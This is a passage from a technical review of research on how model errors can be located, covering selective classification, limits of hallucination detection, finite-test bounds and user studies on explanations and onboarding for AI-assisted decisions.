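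Each submission lowers the overall error rate by the group's share of inputs times the reduction in error within the group. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% on a group that makes up 5% of inputs lowers the overall rate by one percentage point, so a model with a 10% error rate can be improved by that much at most ten times. Even if nobody can improve the model on a group, the task itself may not be hard. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that the data may lack representative members of the group, or the features that would predict their outcomes.

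The reversal argument does not cover regions where the model errs on less than half the inputs. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, extend it to such regions for models that output a probability. Take a group of patients to whom a model gives a 0.9 chance of returning to the hospital. If that figure is right, the average squared error will be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Suppose an assessor correctly predicts an average of 0.25 instead. Then only 70% of these patients return, because

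0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25,

and the developer can improve the model by changing 0.9 to 0.7. The label "return" stays the same, so reversing would not have helped.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that an assessor can beat the model's own estimate of its loss only if the model's probabilities are miscalibrated on some group that the assessor can distinguish. Such miscalibration also guarantees that an assessor can do better, except near a probability of 0.5, where the squared error is about 0.25 for either outcome. In their experiments, assessors had a larger advantage over models that were worse calibrated across groups. The assessor's advantage that Rabanser and Papernot tracked on image classifiers may therefore partly reflect unfinished training.

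An assessor with information the model lacks is an exception. For example, a hospital may buy a model trained on X-rays from many other hospitals and also have its own doctors' observations. It can use those observations to find errors that no amount of further training on the X-rays would remove.

### Accepting only outputs that cannot be wrong

A user could look for outputs that are certain to be right instead of looking for errors. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) shows when this is possible, assuming that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule belongs to a known set of candidates. The method keeps every candidate that fits all the training data, and accepts an input only if all of these candidates give it the same label. The true rule is one of them, so every accepted input gets the correct label.

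Suppose a blood test gives values from 0 to 100, and a patient is ill if the value is at or above an unknown cutoff. In the training data, the highest value for a healthy patient is 41 and the lowest for an ill patient is 47. Every cutoff above 41 and up to 47 fits these data. These cutoffs all label values up to 41 "healthy" and values of 47 or more "ill", so the method accepts those outputs. It rejects the values in between, which make up 6% of inputs if the values are evenly spread. With m training patients, the rejected share averages about 2/m, or 0.2% for 1,000 patients.

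No method with the same guarantee can accept more inputs. A method that labelled a value of 44 "ill" would be wrong if the true cutoff were 45, which also fits the training data.

For a finite set of N candidate rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the acceptance rate is at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

with probability 1 − δ. For example, ten yes-or-no features allow 180 rules that join two conditions with "and". If one of these is the true rule for the labels, 1,000 training cases guarantee an acceptance rate of at least 87% with 95% confidence.

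A method can also have to reject many more inputs. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 product types is faulty, and any of them could be the one. Each fault-free type in the training data eliminates just one candidate rule, so until the faulty type turns up, the method has to reject every type it has not seen. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes a general limit on rejections that depends on the "star number", roughly the largest number of inputs that candidate rules can single out one at a time, as they do with the product types. If this number is finite, rejections grow at most with the logarithm of the number of cases. For the blood test, a method that learned each patient's true label after deciding would reject about 14 of the first 1,000 patients.

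With infinitely many candidates, the method may reject everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example where the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and a straight line between the arcs separates the labels. For any new point between two neighbouring training points on an arc, some line fits all the training data but cuts off that point. The method therefore never accepts a new input, however much data it has trained on. When the inputs instead form a finite number of bell-shaped clusters, the guaranteed acceptance rate approaches 100% as the training data grow.

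A single wrong label can break the guarantee without warning. Suppose the true cutoff in the blood test is 44, but one record wrongly lists a patient with a value of 43 as ill. Cutoffs above 41 and up to 43 still fit the data, so the method accepts "ill" for every patient with a value of 43, although they are healthy. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, do not assume that a perfect rule exists, so their method can only match the best candidate rule on the inputs it accepts, and that rule may make errors. An exact version of their method is also hard to compute. Where outcomes are partly random, no output is certain, and a user has to use a probability threshold such as Chow's rule.

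### Can true statements reveal false ones?

Nobody can list the candidate rules for what is true in the world, but a language model's developer has a great deal of mostly true text. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector could learn from true statements alone to recognise a model that produces false ones.

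They start from a list of candidate "languages", each of which is the set of statements that would be true in one possible world. One of them, K, is the real one. An opponent presents statements from K one at a time, in any order and with repeats, but must eventually present every one. G is the set of statements that the language model can produce. After each statement, the detector guesses whether

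G ⊆ K,

which means that everything the model can produce is true. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if all its guesses are right from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists exactly when some method can identify K itself in the limit. E. Mark Gold introduced this identification problem in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls his results on when it can be solved "drastically negative".

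In one half of the proof, a method that has settled on K checks all possible statements in order, so it eventually reaches any false one that the model can produce. The other half applies a working detector to each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. Eventually, the opponent's statements rule out every candidate that lacks a true statement and the detector rules out every candidate that contains a false one, so the first candidate on the list to survive both checks is K.

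Gold's best-known example shows how identification can fail. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The candidates for the set of true statements are all the finite sets, plus the infinite set that contains every statement. The language model in this example can produce every statement, so it is free of falsehoods only if all of them are true.

1. The opponent presents 1, 2, 3, … in order. If all statements are true, the detector must at some point guess "no false statements". Say it does so after statement 50.
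2. The opponent now repeats statements 1 to 50. If only these 50 are true, the detector must eventually change its guess to "some false statements".
3. Once it does, the opponent continues with statement 51, and the cycle starts again.

You cannot tell from a finite list of true statements whether every statement is true or only those on the list. If the detector stops changing its guess, it is wrong in one of these two cases. If it never stops, the opponent ends up presenting every statement, and the detector never settles on the right guess.

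In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for identification. Each candidate L must have a finite "tell-tale" subset T such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. The infinite set in Gold's example has no tell-tale, because every finite subset T of it is itself a candidate.

Labelled false statements remove the obstacle. Suppose the opponent has to present every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector guesses that the model produces no false statements until it sees a statement labelled false that the model can produce, then changes its guess permanently. If only the first 50 statements are true, the label on statement 51 is enough. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection of candidates.

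Success in the limit is a weak guarantee, however. While the detector is still guessing "no false statements", nobody can tell whether the model is truthful or the relevant label has yet to arrive, and there is no bound on how long that label can take. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that the number of examples needed in the limit can depend on the truth itself and on the order of the examples. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled false statements a detector needs in practice, and what happens when some labels are wrong.

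The impossibility result also applies only to models that can produce infinitely many statements. If G is finite, a detector can guess "some false statements" until every member of G has appeared among the true ones. A detector can use the same method on any single statement, treating it as false until it appears. This method is correct in the limit, but it is useless in practice because it rejects every true answer that nobody has presented yet. A detector that fails in Gold's sense could still be right about most answers to ordinary questions. The theorem rules out a general guarantee from true statements alone. Assessors do not depend on such a guarantee, because they train on marked errors as well as correct outputs.

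### Generating answers and judging them

Producing true statements can be easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm can learn from true statements alone to generate new true ones in the limit (cited by Karbasi and colleagues). Such an algorithm may stick to a narrow range of safe statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) find that, for models that have to match the whole range of their training text, generating valid answers is at least as hard as judging whether answers are valid.

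Their judging task mixes valid responses and randomly chosen errors in equal parts. Any language model can serve as a judge by classifying a response as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the share of errors among the responses that the model generates, and let err_j be its error rate as a judge. If the training text contains no errors,

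err ≥ 2 · err_j − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, compares two shares of responses above the threshold: the share in the model's own output and the share in the training text. It is a measure of miscalibration at that one threshold. Standard training on text makes it small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce the loss.

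Birthdays give a worked example, with invented figures. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 80% of people, and for the other 20% it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. For the unknown people, the right date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model misjudges it as an error. These dates make up 20% of the valid half of the test, or 10% of the whole. The model judges all the wrong dates correctly, and δ is zero. The bound is therefore

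2 × 0.10 − 1/364 ≈ 0.197.

The model actually generates a wrong date 0.2 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9% of the time, so the bound is close to exact here.

The share of facts that a model has not learned can be estimated from its training text. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in that text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds because a text with many facts that appear only once is likely to be missing many others.

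This limits how well a model can avoid errors when it has to answer, which is different from how well anyone can locate them. In the birthday example, the errors are easy to locate because the model spreads its probability over 365 dates for exactly the people it knows nothing about. Nobody could correct these answers by reversing them, but the model could reply "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid, and note that a system could avoid all errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and declining the rest. Its probabilities would not match the training text, so δ would be large and the bound would allow an error rate of zero.

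### What a finite test can rule out

Real tests stop after a limited number of cases. If a model errs on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it makes no errors on n randomly chosen cases is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A model with a 1% error rate has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 of making no errors on 300 random cases. Passing all 300 therefore excludes only error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n cases without an error exclude rates above 3/n, so excluding rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. No number of random cases can establish that the rate is exactly zero.

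Such a test reveals even less about where errors might be. A region that contains 1% of inputs supplies three of the 300 cases on average. If all three outputs are correct, the error rate in that region could still be 63%, since a model with that error rate would get all three right about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). There is also a 5% chance that the test includes no cases from the region. A developer who wants to exclude error rates above 1% in each of 20 regions needs about 300 error-free cases from each, or 6,000 in total. Even then, a region with a 1% error rate has a 5% chance of passing, so 95% confidence in all 20 regions at once requires more cases.

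The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test cases. This assumption can matter a lot, since some assessors do well on familiar tasks but badly on new ones.

### Rare errors that lie close to most inputs

Random tests can miss errors that a deliberate search finds easily. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this with an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to determine which sphere the point is on.

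A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. By the rule of thumb, its error rate was below about 1 in 7 million. Gilmer and colleagues then moved random points along their spheres in small steps that increased the network's loss. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

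Geometry explains why errors can be both so rare and so close. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. A cap around the north pole that contains 1% of the sphere's surface therefore has to reach almost down to the equator, and most points are a short distance from its edge. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that a cap is the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the average point, and Gilmer and colleagues derive a bound from this result. If errors make up a share μ of the sphere's surface in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

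Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance.

A cap is also a very simple error region, since a single condition defines it, namely that the point lies north of a certain line. So even a very simple error boundary can pass close to most inputs. A user who tests a point and gets a correct output can't assume that the model is right everywhere nearby. This matters little if inputs arrive at random, but a lot if someone is looking for inputs that make the model fail.

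The bound does not make errors inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, better suited to the task, on unlimited data, and it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. When they trained the same network on only a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of the 500 numbers that determine its decision boundary were outside the range needed for perfect accuracy.

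Photographs and other real inputs do not fill a sphere evenly, so the bound may not apply to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the result as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that image classifiers must have errors close to most inputs. Gilmer and colleagues' own test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, supports this reading. They constructed an imaginary error region that covered 1% of the images and was, on average, 6.59 away from an image. An ordinary network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of these images would therefore allow errors to lie much further from most inputs than the network's do.

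## Do explanations help users see where a model errs?

Even if nobody can locate all of a model's errors, a user usually has to judge only one output at a time, so many systems show an explanation with each output. For a classifier, the explanation often lists the features that mattered most, or highlights the most important words or part of an image. For a language model, it is usually a written rationale. Unlike a description of a failure pattern, which covers a group of inputs, such an explanation covers one output and doesn't show how often the model errs.

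### What an explanation can reveal

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* separates three things a user may understand: the task decision boundary f (the true labels), the model's decision boundary g (the model's labels), and the model error z, which marks where f and g differ and so corresponds to the error boundary. Most explanation methods use only the model, so an explanation can improve a user's beliefs about g. The paper argues that it can't, on its own, improve their beliefs about f or z. A user who knows the true label doesn't need an explanation to see whether the output is wrong. If the user doesn't know the label, the explanation adds information only about g, and the output already shows the model's answer for that input.

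In the paper's example, an alien who understands no human language watches a model sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model associates this string with sport, but not whether the text is about sport.

The invented hospital model that uses only age shows the same limit. For every output, an accurate explanation is "age". A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant here can see that the model's reason is bad, but can't use the explanation to tell the 300 patients the model gets wrong from the 700 it gets right, because the reason is equally bad for both groups.

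An irrelevant feature is a better warning of error when the model relies on it for only some inputs. Suppose a model labels 100 chest X-rays "collapsed lung". For 60 of them, the explanation highlights the edge of the lung, and 57 of these labels are right. For the other 40, it highlights a tube that doctors inserted to treat the condition, and only 24 are right. A doctor who knows what the tube is for can check those 40 and find 16 of the 19 errors. Someone who doesn't know this sees the same highlights but has no reason to doubt one group more than the other. Even the doctor should not reject all 40 labels, because 24 of them are right even though the model relied on the tube.

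Users can also misjudge what is relevant. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" helps a model identify fakes, because all the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels and people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the neighbourhood. A user who thought the word was irrelevant and distrusted every output that relied on it would reject many correct ones.

The argument depends on the user's beliefs staying fixed, so it doesn't rule out learning from feedback. If the alien found out which outputs were wrong, it could learn that the model often errs when a certain string is highlighted, much as players of CAJA learned where their adviser erred without any skill at the task. A developer could also give users this information directly. The paper suggests telling them, for example, that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. In both cases,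 the information about errors comes from true labels, not from the explanation.

The paper also reports an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw the person's age and education, a model's prediction, and which of the two features had mattered more to that prediction. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B". This group agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the rest. Part of that gap comes from the design, because half of the predictions contradicted the common belief that education matters more than age and raises income. Anyone who held this belief and ignored the model would have agreed with its predictions half the time.

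Among the 70 participants who held this belief, the explanation had a small effect. When the prediction fitted their belief, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation named education and 84% if it named age. When the prediction went against their belief, they agreed 22% to 25% of the time, whichever feature the explanation named. The researchers invented the profiles, so there were no true incomes, and the experiment measured agreement rather than the ability to spot errors.

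### When people and models make the same errors

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used real census records for a similar task. Each of 72 online workers judged 40 people's incomes, saw information from a model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. The workers alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Showing workers the model's confidence led them to follow the model more often when its confidence was above 80%, but did not make their final answers more accurate.

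A second experiment replaced the confidence score with a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. The chart had no visible effect on when people followed the model or on how often they were right. But only nine people saw the chart, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing workers the model's confidence did not improve accuracy because people and the model tended to err on the same cases. When the model's confidence was low, the workers' own judgement was no better. With two labels, a person who chooses between their own answer and the model's is certain to be wrong only where both are wrong. The table shows the effect of overlap between their errors, using the accuracies from this experiment and three invented degrees of overlap.

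| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the person wrong | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person shares all the model's errors | 25% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| Errors are independent | 9% | 16% | 26% | 91% |
| No shared errors | 0% | 25% | 35% | 100% |

In the first row, nobody can do better than always following the model. An explanation could help only if it taught the person something new about the case that led them to reject the answer they and the model had both given. This seems unlikely when the person and the model err for the same reason, because a bad explanation will then look sensible to them.

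### More accuracy or more acceptance?

Several earlier studies had found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in these studies were much more accurate than the people. In a study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with help from a model that was right 87% of the time.

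In such a setting, an explanation can raise accuracy without helping anyone spot errors. Suppose a model is right on a share a of inputs, and explanations increase a user's acceptance of right and wrong outputs by the same amount d. With two labels, the user's accuracy changes by

a·d − (1 − a)·d = (2a − 1)·d.

If the model is 87% accurate and a user accepts its answers 10 percentage points more often, the user's accuracy rises by 7.4 points. The user would have been even more accurate by accepting every answer.

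Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. In the main study, around 100 people in each condition judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. One group worked alone, another saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the model most, and for the law questions it was a short argument written by a person.

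On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw explanatory highlights were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer lowered people's accuracy where the model was wrong. Highlights chosen by a person were not significantly better than those from the model.

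The researchers also tried showing evidence for the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was low. People agreed with these doubtful recommendations less often, but those who doubted an answer to a law question still had to find a better one, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

On book reviews, however, highlights improved people's accuracy by 5% where the model was wrong. Most of the model's errors were on reviews that nearly everyone judged correctly without help. The researchers suggest that people noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the model less. But the model could also add little on this task, because it was seldom right where people struggled. Seeing its recommendations and confidence raised people's accuracy by only 2% relative to working alone, compared with 20% on the law questions.

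A later meta-analysis of more than 300 results also found that neither explanations nor confidence displays significantly affected the performance of people working with AI, according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

### Written explanations from language models

A highlight only points to part of the input, whereas a language model's rationale can contain facts and arguments that the user did not have. But users may struggle to tell good rationales from bad ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 for three models, only slightly better than guessing. The models' own confidence, which participants did not see, had an AUROC of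 0.75 to 0.78.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment, the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". When the researchers kept only the judgements where the stated certainty happened to match the model's confidence, people were better at recognising wrong answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they still did not give more right answers themselves, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model.

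*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources. Its 308 participants answered two-option questions with help from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. The assistant's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates, and the final one assumes that people would behave the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time.

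| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User accuracy, model 50% right | User accuracy, model 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Participants who saw only the model's answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. With explanations, participants accepted more answers of both kinds, while with sources they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Sources alone are best for catching errors, but adding an explanation raises users' overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. A developer who measured only overall accuracy could therefore choose a display that makes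 errors harder to spot.

Explanations did better in the experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) than the paper's summary suggests. The participants were high-school graduates in five groups of 25. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, to hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

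| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the table, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell the difference, and that reasoning made people more trusting whether the answer was right or wrong. People who saw the two-sided arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers, seven points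 below the group that saw no explanation. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The benefit also depended on what people knew. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 47% of the time with no explanation and 51% to 59% with one. Those who said they knew the solution immediately scored 80% with no explanation and 62% to 79% with one. These subgroups are small, but the second result fits the argument that people who know the true answer don't need an explanation.

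### Answers that are cheap to check

The strongest argument for explanations is that some of them make an answer much easier to check than to find. For example, showing from scratch that 8,051 is not prime means trying one possible divisor after another. If the explanation is "8,051 = 83 × 97", the user can check it with one multiplication, which would also expose a false factorisation. The user only needs to know how to multiply. There is no equally short proof that a number is prime that most people could check by hand.

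*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier studies found no benefit because the explanations in their tasks didn't make the AI's answer easier to check. For example, some participants had to estimate the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the ingredients. Estimating and adding up the calories in each ingredient takes about as much effort as judging the whole meal. The study presents evidence that explanations can reduce acceptance of wrong answers even when the system doesn't force people to think about them.

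A cheap check may still not be worth making. Suppose accepting a wrong answer costs l, a share e of answers are wrong, and a check that catches every error costs c. Checking every answer pays on average only if

c < e·l.

With CAJA's payoffs and error rate, a check is worth at most 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 cents. If only 2% of answers were wrong, a check would be worth at most 0.32 cents. So as models improve, explanations have to become easier to check, or users will reasonably stop checking them.

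People often skip checks even when errors are common. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who were offered sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and would have done better anyway.

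Some explanations of wrong answers included facts that showed the answer was wrong. For example, the assistant claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. The framework of the three boundaries excludes such cases because it assumes that an explanation contains nothing the model could have used to improve its answer. When the explanation contradicted itself, participants gave the right answer 30% of the time and accepted the wrong one 70% of the time. When the explanation was consistent, they gave the right answer 17% of the time. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed.

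People may rate an explanation as more useful without finding more errors. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divided a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems into self-contained steps, each linked to the earlier steps it used. In the study, 37 participants saw this format and 43 saw ordinary step-by-step solutions. Each person judged four solutions, two of them wrong. The group with the new format rated it significantly more useful and easier to use than the other group rated theirs, but judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68%. The difference in accuracy was not significant. The new solutions were about three times as long, which Schröppel suggests may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer steps.

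## Can users be taught in advance where a model fails?

Users see an explanation together with the output it explains. Before users start work, a developer could instead teach them which inputs the model gets wrong. Researchers call this onboarding. How much it could help depends on how well people judge a model without it.

### What people expect without any teaching

Someone who watches a language model solve a physics problem will probably expect it to manage simple sums. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step from one observed answer to other questions the human generalisation function. Let b(x) be a person's belief that the model will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′) the same belief after the person has seen the model's answer to another question, x′. The change in belief is

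Δ = b(x | x′) − b(x).

Researchers asked online workers to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 replies on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law exams to puzzles designed to be hard for language models. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. To find pairs that did change estimates, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the replies so far and used it to choose most of the pairs for the next round. BERT also predicted changes in belief better than larger and newer language models did, so people generalise in patterns that a fairly simple program can learn.

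These beliefs matter because people tend to use a model for what they think it can do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people find easier. A user may correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic but wrongly conclude that the second is good at mathematics in general. With ten questions of each kind, the results would be as follows.

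| Model | Questions the user asks | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Second | 30 | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The second model is right on every input where the first is right, yet its user sees a lower accuracy. Vafa and colleagues prove that this can happen with any such pair of models, as long as neither model is always right or always wrong.

Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm errors do. The second model gives ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so it is worse only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. In the study, larger models fitted people's expectations better when mistakes mattered little, but did worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people drew overconfident conclusions about them from a few answers. These results rest on a program's predictions of what people would believe, not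 on users' actual choices. The largest models in the study, such as GPT-4, are also long out of date, and many people now have far more experience with language models.

### Teaching with selected examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to correct users' beliefs with a short course of examples. They assume that people judge a new case by similar cases they remember. A user starts with some habit of relying on the model or not. From each example, the user learns whether to rely on the model for all cases within a certain distance of that example. If several examples apply to a case, they act as votes, with closer ones counting for more. If none applies, the user keeps the old habit.

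A program chooses the examples one at a time, always adding the one that would most reduce the errors of a user who learns in this way. If all the cases near an example call for the same decision, the user's error after m examples satisfies

L_m ≤ (1 − 1/e) L* + (1/e) L₀,

where L₀ is the error without teaching and L* is the error with the best possible m examples. If teaching could at best reduce the error from 30% to 10%, the program's choice is sure to bring it down to about 17% or less.

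The guarantee holds only for this imagined learner, and the program also needs information about where the user would make mistakes without the AI. In one set of simulations, learners who had seen 30 examples were 6.4 percentage points less accurate than someone who always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves. The gap was 13.5 points when the program lacked information about the learner's own errors, not far below the 16.7 points with no teaching. The program also lacked this information in the experiment with real people.

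In that experiment, 150 online workers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers had removed a helpful sentence from each passage, which gave workers a reason to let an AI answer for them. They first examined a real question-answering model but found only a few small regions where it erred, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, such as football, music and politics, and always wrong on the others.

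One group of 50 workers studied nine examples. For each one, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, and wrote down a lesson. They could reread their lessons during the 15-question test. A second group had no lessons but, unlike the first, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The table gives the average word overlap between the final answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

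| Group | All questions | Worker answered | AI answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Lessons, all 50 workers | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Lessons, 25 who wrote the right rules | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Lessons, 25 who did not | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Overall, the lessons gave no advantage over seeing the AI's answers. Half of the workers who studied the examples inferred the right rules from them. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question, such as "AI is good at people" where the topic was musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Workers with the right rules scored nine points higher than the rest, but they may have been more careful readers.

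The last column is the most discouraging. The AI was right on 7 of the 15 test questions, so a worker who chose at random which questions to leave to it would score about 47% on those questions, and one who followed the right rules would score close to 100%. The 25 workers who had written the right rules scored 53%. Although they had the rules in front of them, nearly half of the questions they left to the AI were on topics where it always failed. Perhaps they used the AI as a last resort when they could not find the answer in the incomplete passage.

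### Warnings beside the doubtful cases

A system can warn users as each case comes up, so they don't have to remember a rule and recognise when it applies. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* by displaying a short warning next to each case from a group on which the AI did badly. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. A third of the workers had no AI, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw the answers along with warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

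Each worker judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, 2 of the 5 in one weak group and 1 of the 5 in the other. For the reviews, the weak groups were texts of fewer than 50 words and texts with more than three exclamation marks.

On reviews and birds, workers with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than workers with no AI. Adding the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy over the AI alone on any of the three tasks, but with only about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so this AI could do little to improve their accuracy.

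The warnings clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, which contained two kinds of woodpecker. In that group, workers who saw the AI's answers without a warning did worse than those with no AI, and the warnings removed this harm. On the other tasks, workers who saw the warnings tended to do better on ordinary cases, apparently because they accepted more of the AI's answers there. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI looks more reliable when its failures are confined to known groups.

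In the fake review task, workers left much of the information they were given unused. There were only two labels, so a worker who accepted the AI's answers on ordinary reviews and reversed them in both weak groups would get 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of 30 right, or 87%. A worker who accepted every answer would get 22 right, or 73%. Workers who saw the warnings averaged less than 73%. Cabrera and colleagues think these workers did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. An instruction to choose the opposite label might have been easier to act on than a percentage.

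### Written rules and a training course

In a later study, Mozannar and colleagues taught users the regions and descriptions that IntegrAI had produced, instead of leaving them to work out the rules themselves. The training starts with a card that gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on a few subgroups. Each region then has one lesson, in which the user tries an example, sees whether they and the AI were right, and reads a description of the region with advice to use or ignore the AI there. The user can also browse other examples from the region. At the end, the user repeats the lessons whose examples they got wrong.

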